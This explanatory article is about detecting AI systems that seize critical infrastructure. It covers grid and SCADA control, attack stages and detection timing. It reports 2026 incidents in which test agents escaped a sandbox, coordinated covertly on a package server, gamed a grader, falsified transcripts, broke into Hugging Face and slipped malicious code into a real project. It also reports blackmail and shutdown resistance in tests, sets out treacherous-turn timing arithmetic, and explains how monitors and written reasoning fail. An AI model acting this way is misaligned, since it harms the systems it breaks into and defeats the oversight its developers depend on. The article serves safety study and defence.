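# Detecting an AI system that is seizing control of critical infrastructure: the problem of early warning

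## What would early warning of an AI seizing infrastructure consist of?

Early warning means recognising a danger while people can still prevent the harm, as meteorologists do with hurricanes and air-defence staff do with missiles. The danger here is that an AI system, working against the people responsible for it, takes control of the networks and machinery that supply electricity, water or telecommunications. No AI is known to have done this, but the question is practical because AI systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision and utilities are letting them help run the equipment.

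An *AI agent* is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little or no human input between them. It may search files, run code, send messages or hand parts of the work to other agents. The most widely used definition of *loss of control* comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts. Loss of control occurs when one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. An agent that breaks a rule but stops when an engineer cancels its password falls well short of this definition.

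The high bar suits early warning poorly, because the easier remedies are gone by the time the definition applies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, under which control fails once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. That would catch trouble sooner, but it would also catch a lot of ordinary software misbehaviour. Both groups distinguish *passive* loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer practically take them back, from *active* loss of control, in which an AI works around human oversight, as it would in seizing infrastructure.

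*Critical infrastructure* means systems whose failure would quickly endanger lives or the economy. The US government lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, communications, transport and health care.

Experts disagree about how likely these scenarios are. Bengio and colleagues call them hypothesised, and report that some experts find them implausible while others think they could plausibly lead to human extinction. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 empirical studies of properties such as deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating means that supporting evidence exists but comes largely from artificial settings, and is not an estimate of probability. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it predates a July 2026 test during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for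 sharing AI models.

Nothing comparable has happened to a power grid. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) reports that the saboteurs who attacked Germany's grid around the start of September 2026 were people using fairly primitive means. The Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS (2026) reported in *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* that a run of intrusions at American water systems the same summer also showed no evidence of AI. Most of the victims were small towns whose equipment was exposed to the open internet and protected only by default or weak passwords.

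### How operators control physical equipment

*Operational technology* means the computers, controllers and sensors that run physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, which Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) describe in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, a US government handbook. In a water tower, for example, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with a set point, the level the engineers want, and works out a correction. An actuator, here a pump or a valve, makes the correction, and the sensor measures again. Control loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, and each cycle can run without a person.

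People work one level higher, in the control room. The control room relies on a *SCADA* system (supervisory control and data acquisition) when the equipment is spread over a wide area, as with a grid or a pipeline. In one layout from Stouffer and colleagues, a central computer requests data from each remote site at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends out new set points as required. The messages travel by telephone line, cable, fibre, radio, microwave or satellite. Many systems also receive a common time signal from navigation satellites, which lets engineers put measurements from distant sites in the right order.

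A grid operator rarely sees the grid directly. She relies on a picture that computers assemble from messages, so whoever can alter the messages can alter what she sees. The incidents a utility may face, according to Stouffer and colleagues, include false readings that hide a change or lead the operator to take a harmful action.

Operational technology used to be isolated from other computers. Companies have since connected it to their office networks so that managers can monitor production and engineers can diagnose faults remotely. As a result, an intruder who breaks into the email system may be able to reach the systems that control equipment such as pumps.

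Disrupting telecommunications links can cause a blackout even when nobody touches the power equipment. In a scenario described by Stouffer and colleagues, a disruption of the microwave network leaves the grid's controllers without monitoring or control. A large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that can also stop water treatment and pipelines.

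*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists data centres, networks, power, production and robots as what an advanced AI would depend on to operate at global scale. If that is right, a seizure need not begin with a blackout, because an AI whose computers draw power from the grid would lose by switching it off. A blackout may therefore be the wrong warning sign for officials to wait for.

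### The stages, and who could see each one

An AI that started on its developer's servers, with no authorised role at any utility, would have to go through several stages before it could open a circuit breaker. The stages are listed below in their natural order, though they could overlap.

| Stage | What would happen | Who is best placed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving its limits | The agent uses tools, files or connections that its developer or user had ruled out | The AI developer, or the company running the agent |
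| Gaining computing power and access | It obtains servers, accounts, money or passwords | Cloud providers, banks, the owners of the accounts |
| Spreading | Copies or helper agents run in more places and enter more organisations | Network providers, security firms, the organisations entered |
| Reaching control equipment | It crosses from a utility's office network into operational technology | The utility's security staff |
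| Acting | It changes settings, blocks commands or falsifies readings | Control-room operators and field crews |

Governments are missing from the right-hand column because, apart from what intelligence agencies pick up, they would mostly learn of each stage from somebody else. However, they could combine reports from different sources. An agency that heard about both a strange cloud account and a strange login at a waterworks might see a significance that the cloud provider and the waterworks would each miss.

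The first stage is the best one to catch, but fewer people can monitor it than any other stage. In a study from the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that detection relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy that no developer monitors.

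The second stage at least has a vocabulary. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a distinction from intelligence work between an *indicator*, a behaviour that analysts choose in advance as a sign of danger, and an *indication*, which is evidence that the behaviour is occurring. One of the paper's seven indicators is unauthorised resource acquisition, which covers an AI obtaining extra permissions, reaching restricted services or recruiting human helpers. Cloud companies' identity checks are a natural place to look for it. Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably pass such checks, but that finding rests on tests from 2025, which are too old to rely on now. Detection at this stage matters because, as Somani and colleagues warn, containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

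Defenders would sometimes notice an AI system spreading through their network. But in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026), a security executive says that AI agents can already survey a network and sift large volumes of data without necessarily setting off alerts. Another points out that an AI can easily be patient. CBINEWS reports that University of Toronto researchers built a self-spreading program around a freely available 2025 model, and that it found known flaws and moved through a corporate test network by itself.

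After that, an attack can speed up sharply. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that, in a laboratory the consultancy Booz Allen had cut off from outside networks, AI models went from a foothold at the perimeter to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The models met every objective in all eight scenarios. A working utility has staff and odd old equipment that a laboratory may not reproduce, so the result doesn't predict how long a real attack would take. It does show that a utility cannot count on having days between the fourth stage and the fifth.

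### An AI alone, a person with an AI, and an AI with a login

Much of that path would look the same if a person were directing the AI, and this is the version that has occurred. In July 2026, CBINEWS reported, attackers used a system built on open-source AI agents, with up to eight sub-agents dividing the work, to break into government mail systems, a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies. They stole data and passwords.

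AI models are also becoming able to carry out the next step, planning an attack on industrial equipment. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about potential targets and had them assemble complete attack plans in 2,520 attempts. Three models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, according to Sabin, while three others that Frenos also classed as frontier models succeeded between 17.9 and 31.9 per cent of the time. Frenos sells security to this industry and did not name the models, and the plans have not been tested in a real plant. The results are still worrying evidence about human attackers with AI tools, but they show only that an AI is capable of planning attacks, not that it would do so on its own, because researchers set every task.

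If a person is directing the AI, police or diplomats can try to find whoever is in control, but nobody can call off an AI acting alone. An incident can shift from one case to the other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the possibility that people deliberately release highly autonomous systems. An attacker who did this might also lose control of them.

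An AI that already has legitimate access fits the table worst. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, describe AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and they expect fewer openings for people to step in or reverse course. An AI in such a role could go straight from the first stage to the last. There would be no suspicious account for a cloud provider to notice and no suspicious login for a firewall to flag. The only outward sign might be a permitted system giving a permitted kind of command at the wrong moment, which is also what a software fault looks like.

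Bengio and colleagues name three features of an AI's surroundings that this risk depends on: how critical the systems around it are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A utility decides all three when it installs the AI, so it can know beforehand which of its AI systems could do serious damage and watch those most closely.

### The test of a useful warning

A sign is worth having only if people can still do something with it. Gruetzemacher divides the handling of an incident into detection, verification, response and recovery. If response is split into deciding and acting, a warning is useful when

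$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{verify}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

All the times run from the moment a recognisable sign first exists, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The *warning time*, $T_{\text{harm}}$, is the time from that moment until nobody can prevent serious harm any more. The first term can be by far the largest, because it includes any time an intruder spends in a system undiscovered, which security staff call *dwell time*. The last term ends when the countermeasure takes effect, which may be well after somebody gives the order.

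Suppose an AI agent has escaped its restrictions and will be able to cause a regional blackout in nine days (all numbers in this example are invented). On the first day, it rents servers through an account that nobody at the cloud provider can fully explain. On the ninth day, circuit breakers at three substations open without a command from the control room, and operators have fifteen minutes before the failure spreads too far to recover from.

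| | Unexplained cloud account | Breakers opening uncommanded |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 12 hours | 1 minute |
| Verify | 72 hours | 10 minutes |
| Decide | 24 hours | 15 minutes |
| Act | 12 hours | 20 minutes |
| **Total** | **120 hours** | **46 minutes** |
| **Time to serious harm** | **216 hours** | **15 minutes** |

The cloud account passes the test with four days to spare. But almost every account like it belongs to a thief or to an engineer who forgot to fill in a form, so the 72 hours of checking will most likely end with someone closing the case. The breakers leave much less room for doubt, but the response arrives 31 minutes late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) uses Hemingway's line about bankruptcy, "Gradually, and then suddenly," to describe how loss of control would happen. In the gradual part, $T_{\text{harm}}$ and $t_{\text{verify}}$ are both large,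 and both shrink as the evidence gets clearer. Early warning is possible only if $T_{\text{harm}}$ shrinks more slowly than the delays on the other side of the inequality.

Real officials would be worse off than the people in the example because they would not know the time to serious harm, shown in the bottom row. A utility can measure its own delays in a drill, but it can only guess how quickly an opponent or fault it has not yet identified will cause harm. If harm were three days away instead of nine, the same 120-hour response to the cloud account would fail. Gruetzemacher thinks some incidents could move faster than humans can make decisions. Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents may not be detectable after deployment, in which case the first term, the time to detection, has no limit and shortening the other three would not help.

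Delays caused by people can be shortened. Suppose the utility in the example had agreed beforehand that an operator who confirms uncommanded switching may cut off the control network at once, and had installed a switch that does it in three minutes. The decision would then take no time, the total would fall to 14 minutes, and the response would come with a minute to spare. The drawback is that a mistaken confirmation would also cut off the network, with no senior official there to stop it.

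## How were AI agents that broke their limits noticed in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations in two incidents. Both began as tests of how well AI models can hack, and neither involved a power grid or a water system. Investigators have published dates for both incidents, and times to the minute for one, so real delays can replace the invented ones above.

### Missed signs at OpenAI

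OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. The agents work in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that is supposed to keep them off the internet and away from the company's other systems. OpenAI switches off some of its usual safeguards for these tests to find out the most a model can do. The agents could reach only a few shared services, including Artifactory, a server from which they installed software packages.

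According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent first wrote a file to a package server on 20 April. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, using the server as a message board, which nobody had planned. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

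People saw some of this as it happened. Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the server, and the next day a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym. They also worked out that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

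Detection and verification both worked on 27 June, but the decision failed. This alert was probably easy to excuse because scanning a network is roughly what one expects from software told to hack things.

A more obvious sign came late on 4 July, when agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone other than its owners had administrator control. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

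Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the public internet at 00:06 on 8 July, and by that afternoon they were exchanging messages through the new server, this time in folder names. The rebuild had erased the old messages. But OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an unreleased research model, during the weeks when the first board was in use, and the company thinks this training probably made the idea of a board more obvious to the agents.

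### Hugging Face saw the attack but not the attacker

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the web and posted them for the other agents. Early on Saturday 11 July, agents tricked one of Hugging Face's servers into revealing its own credentials. That afternoon they ran their first commands on the company's machines, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several computer clusters.

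Hugging Face found the intrusion without help from OpenAI and had shut the agents out by Monday 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, credits the detection to an AI system that separates real security signals from everyday noise. The connection between several signals revealed the attack. Staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models they tried first refused to help, because a request full of attack code looks the same whether it comes from a victim or an attacker. Staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on the company's own computers.

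Hugging Face could tell that a swarm of autonomous agents had broken in, but not whose they were. It considered whether someone had tricked a commercial model into misbehaving or was running an unrestricted open one, and it reported the break-in to the police. Nobody considered that the agents might come from an AI developer's own test. OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement and contacted the company on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe.

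Two days later, OpenAI faced a second attack, on its own research computers. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its security tool flagged unusual requests linked to the package server's access rights. Agents running on a different unreleased model had found keys and forging code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and had used them to make themselves administrators again. Over the next few hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors, and took full control of an underlying machine. They also opened connections that may have exposed part of the internal network to the internet. At 17:34, agents solved the hacking challenge they had been set. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

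At first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted the company. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Neither company could have explained the break-in alone, and they did not compare notes until nine days after it began.

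OpenAI had much more warning than Hugging Face. Its team first saw the message board about six and a half weeks before the break-in. Hugging Face lost administrator control of its clusters about a day after the first credential leaked, and it took about two days to shut the agents out.

### What investigators understood only afterwards

In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) showed how many agents were involved. Two staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

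Almost anyone who had listed the contents of the server section that held the board would have seen that something was wrong. The section had about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. A first inspection suggested that ordinary software installation accounted for less than 5 per cent of the rest. OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning, but it had concentrated on coding assistants used by its staff rather than on research tests.

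The agents' apparent motive was to get credit for tasks they had not solved by hacking. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, which seem to be impossible, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. The agents worked out how to calculate the answers without doing the hacking, but they expected an automated grader to read the record of their work and disqualify them. They therefore tried to learn how the grader worked, and thought that Hugging Face might hold clues. METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It marked 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in ready-made solutions or other agents' records, with most interested in both. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions.

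The agents were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never switched on, and they could have passed by submitting the calculated answers. An analyst who tried to predict the attack from what an AI stood to gain would have been unlikely to think of Hugging Face, but the secret messages and borrowed credentials were visible whatever the motive.

No agent warned a person, even though many copies of a model were running. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from parts of it. One continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

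Agents also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts (about 7 per cent), an agent made the record show one command while a different one ran. METR saw only small experiments of this kind. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR finding altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Control-room operators would have the same problem if an intruder could falsify their readings.

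METR's account also has limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same OpenAI model that ran about 5 per cent of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that the agents' analysis was misleading. OpenAI also set the period under review, and almost everything METR read dated from 7 to 13 July. The evidence for the missed signs of May and June and for the events of 19 July is therefore OpenAI's own account, which is fairly good evidence of facts that embarrass the company but weaker when the facts flatter it.

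### The test at the UK AI Security Institute

Days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had one too. The institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), dates the activity to 25–28 July and counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the actions came from 10 of those attempts. According to an extract in Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), Claude Mythos 5, an invitation-only Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

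In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. The security group Red Sky Alliance reports that the project's name happened to share a keyword with the test's fictional scenario, and that the agent kept trying for 34 hours. The agent bundled the code with a real bug fix, then created fake online identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

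This agent did not have to escape from anything, because, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains, the institute tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled. Bhushan points out that the agents were able to do more than they had authority to do. An alarm that detects an agent breaking through a barrier would not have gone off, and the attack stopped only because a person read the code.

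AISI has since been adding real-time monitoring to its tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It has also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour that it might have missed.

The institute said its test conditions do not reflect how customers use Mythos 5. But iTnews notes that Anthropic supplies the model, which is intended for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into its generally available counterpart, Fable 5. Invited customers, like the institute, therefore run it without those classifiers.

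### Comparing the delays

Different people noticed different parts of the OpenAI incident, so the table lists it as three episodes. The delay is the time from the start of the behaviour until somebody first noticed it.

| Episode | Start | First sign | Discoverer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board at OpenAI | 12 May | An agent using the board; forbidden internet access | A team at OpenAI | About 2 weeks |
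| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | A connection between several security signals | Hugging Face | About 2 days |
| Attack on OpenAI's research computers | 19 July | Unusual access requests | OpenAI's security tool | |
| Malicious code in the UK test | 25–28 July | The code submitted for approval | The project's maintainer | |

People noticed what the agents were doing much sooner than they understood it. On 20 July, ten weeks after the first message on the board, OpenAI's responders disabled the 311 parts of the server that agents were using to communicate.

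The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reported in mid-September that details of many other cases involving OpenAI's agents had surfaced in the previous two weeks. In one, agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other, and in another they attacked a software repository. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Incidents that take longest to discover are most likely to be missing from a list made this soon, so the true delays are probably longer on average than those in the table.

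### How far the cases carry over to infrastructure

There are good reasons to doubt that these incidents foreshadow a seizure of the grid. The agents had been told to hack something, many had been given impossible tasks, and some safeguards were off. OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. A utility that buys an AI product would normally get it with the safeguards on, but a criminal running an open model would not have them.

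OpenAI could also still stop its agents, because they were running on its computers. If an AI escaped completely, its developer might have no run to stop. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in and breaking out, which have both now happened, from a full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from the inside, which have not. The agents broke out of their limits and got into other organisations' systems, but they never got near equipment that controls valves or circuit breakers.

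In other respects, a real seizure would be harder to notice than these attacks. METR found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but only rarely, and weakly, about hiding from people. Even so, OpenAI took ten weeks to deal with the message board. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would presumably avoid crashing a server with its traffic.

Hugging Face, the victim, was also better prepared than most utilities because it is a technology company with automated analysis of its security alerts and staff able to rebuild its systems quickly. Even so, the agents moved through its computers over a weekend. Discovering an intrusion within two days would have been fast for the small-town waterworks that intruders broke into the same summer. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

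Luck also helped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. The claim that it may be the last is speculation, but the incident does show that several hundred agents can coordinate an attack on a real company while the people running them receive the relevant alerts and do not understand them.

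### Has containment got ahead of detection?

AI companies responded to the summer's incidents by tightening their barriers. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an essay published by the Institute for Security and Technology in December, Verma (2026) argues that this is not enough. She says that a loss of control must be detected before it can be contained, and that the ability to detect it has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

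What happened at OpenAI in the first week of July supports her view. The company repaired the flaw and rebuilt the server, but its leaders had not understood that the agents were working together, and within two days the agents had found another way out. The UK case supports her view for a different reason, since the agents there had no barrier to break.

AI companies have quickly put effort into containment, but the problem is not nearly solved. Labs can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

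The best material for a reply to Verma is in OpenAI's plan of action, which covers detection as well as barriers. The company is extending automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying result. OpenAI says this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running in July. The company made that estimate after it knew what to look for, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the system would handle something new.

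An earlier alert might not have changed much, because people received an alert on 27 June, investigated it correctly and still let the test continue. A new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the new monitoring. OpenAI now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied on 27 June, the test would probably have stopped two weeks before the break-in.

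The monitoring worked in hindsight, but it depended on these agents writing down, often bluntly, what they were doing and why.

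## Would an AI show signs of its aim before it acted?

As far as anyone can tell, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no plan to take control of anything. An AI with such a plan would have a reason to hide it. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether it could, and any early warning from AI developers depends on the answer.

### The case for expecting no warning

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then attacks without warning once it is strong enough to win. It cooperates at first because people would retrain it or switch it off if they learned its aim. The argument assumes that the AI has a goal that outlasts its current task, knows when revealing that goal would make it harder to achieve, and controls its behaviour well enough never to reveal it by accident.

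If all of that holds, good behaviour in tests is almost no evidence of safety, because a safe AI and a patient, dangerous one would both behave well. Bostrom added that the trend would look encouraging until the AI acted on its aim. Clumsy early systems would cause accidents and smarter ones would cause fewer, so developers would conclude that smarter systems are safer.

Holden Karnofsky, who has written about how AI could defeat humanity, expects some warning signs but doubts that they would let people stop a takeover. He compares a takeover to a revolution, where people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together and win. In his scenario, AI systems cause scattered trouble, but nobody stops using AI because of it. This is easier to believe than Bostrom's version, since it requires only that people fail to act on what they see.

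How strong the reason to wait would be depends on how long the AI can expect to last. Suppose that an attempt now would succeed with probability $p$ and a later one with probability $q$, and that developers will replace or retrain the model before then with probability $r$. If the AI gets only one attempt, waiting is the better bet when

$$(1-r)\,q > p$$

If an AI had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding today and a 60 per cent chance next year (both numbers are invented), it should wait unless the chance of being replaced first was above about 92 per cent. If its chance of succeeding today were 30 per cent, a replacement risk above 50 per cent would be enough to make it act now. AI companies release new models every few months, which favours early attempts. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI that expected its successor to share its goal would lose little by being replaced and could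 still wait.

The best reply to Bostrom is that hiding a goal from people who test for it is a difficult skill, and an AI would have to acquire that skill no later than the goal itself. Otherwise, some earlier version would have revealed the goal.

### The case for expecting clumsy attempts first

People who expect visible attempts think that an AI will develop aims before it develops the skill to hide them. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, collects examples from tests in 2025. Anthropic reported that a model tried to blackmail its creator after learning that it would be shut down. The testing company Apollo Research found the same model leaving hidden notes for later versions of itself, and OpenAI's o3 wrote code to block an attempt to switch it off. Researchers had built such tests to provoke bad behaviour, but the results still support this view, because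 a model patient enough for a treacherous turn would have behaved well during them.

Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology describes a gradual sequence in which a model might withhold information, later actively mislead people, and later still act against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time.

Large numbers of copies would help the defenders too if the copies acted independently. If each of $n$ copies of a model had a chance $s$ of doing something revealing, the chance that at least one did so would then be $1-(1-s)^n$. With 1,200 copies, roughly the number that shared OpenAI's message board, a 0.1 per cent chance for each would make the overall chance about 70 per cent. But copies of one model tend to make the same choices, and none of those 1,200 agents tried to warn a person.

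When developers see a clumsy attempt, they train the model not to repeat it, which may remove the aim or may only teach the model to hide the aim better. Tkeshelashvili says people often dismiss such behaviour in working products as glitches, and her worst case is a loss of control so gradual that nobody notices in time. So this view gives good reason to expect signs, but much less reason to expect people to recognise them.

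METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines *rogue deployments*, meaning AI agents running without their company's knowledge or permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), agents at that time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but not to make them very robust. Agents that can start a rogue deployment but not sustain it are the most likely to get caught. The agents in the July incidents fit that description, but later models may not, so the clumsy period may not last.

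### The case that there is no aim to find

Some researchers doubt that AI systems will form lasting aims. They think a model's behaviour comes from its instructions and training, and that most misbehaviour so far has come from models taking an assigned task to excess.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on the limits that people place on AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Keeping control of a power grid while its owners tried to take it back would be a very open-ended task.

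Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that an AI would have to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. A utility would then discover a badly behaved AI while the AI was still sorting maintenance requests. Prospect contrasts the paper with the warnings of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

Bostrom's argument is one reply, since a patient AI would build up a good record in minor jobs. Another is that the agents in the summer's incidents reached Hugging Face with credentials they had found, so nobody had to trust them with anything. Sceptics can answer that the agents got in through ordinary security failures, which people can fix. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call the resilience of society the most neglected defence against AI risks. Utilities have good reason to strengthen their defences, which also work against thieves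 and faults, but stronger defences do not help much until they are in place.

If the sceptics are right about aims, a seizure of infrastructure is less likely, but a harmful act could come with even less notice than a plot would give. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of the UK institute's hacking test while trying to complete an exercise that people had set. An AI like that can do damage without a long-held plan for investigators to uncover beforehand.

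The record for the models of 2026 best fits the expectation of clumsy attempts. But it cannot refute Bostrom, because an AI that successfully hid its aim would leave the same record as a safe one. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but she points out that training may only have taught the models to do well on them. Researchers have had more success measuring whether a model *could* hide something.

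### What a developer can look at

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the *monitorability* of an AI system as how well people can tell from the available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A developer can look for this evidence in four main places.

Models usually work through a hard problem in writing before they act. This text, called the *chain of thought*, can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. It doesn't show reasoning the model does without writing, or anything else the model leaves out. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

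Action records list the commands an agent ran, the files it opened and the messages it sent. An agent must act to pursue its aim, so signs of that aim are harder to keep out of these records than out of its reasoning. But the records do not show intentions, and a harmful command may look the same as a routine one.

A model converts text into long lists of numbers called *activations*, and some tools can now translate these into English. The translation might show a thought that the model never wrote down, but it may also be incomplete or wrong.

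A developer also knows roughly what its computers should be doing. A hidden copy of a model needs processors to run on, so it should show up as work that nobody on the staff started. Checking for such work misses an agent that misbehaves inside an approved job, as OpenAI's agents did, and gets harder once staff let agents start jobs themselves.

Few people read this material directly, because there is too much of it. Developers typically use one AI to monitor another, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains, and bring in a person when the monitor flags something.

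Even complete records help only if someone searches the right ones. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found nothing else as serious. This suggests that there were few such incidents, but the company took about seven months to find the fourth one in records it already had.

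### Written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

In *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. They expected its foundations to erode unless somebody intervened. By December the UK institute had measurements from its tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

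Researchers tested how much models can work out without writing down any steps, using mathematics problems graded by how long a strong competition student would need. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems at the 40-minute level, while no model the researchers had tested before got beyond about six minutes. Unwritten reasoning at the 40-minute level may well be enough to decide on a single harmful step, though not to plan the seizure of a power grid.

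The researchers also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep doing so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The experiment shows how well models can do this when instructed, but it doesn't measure how often they would do it unprompted.

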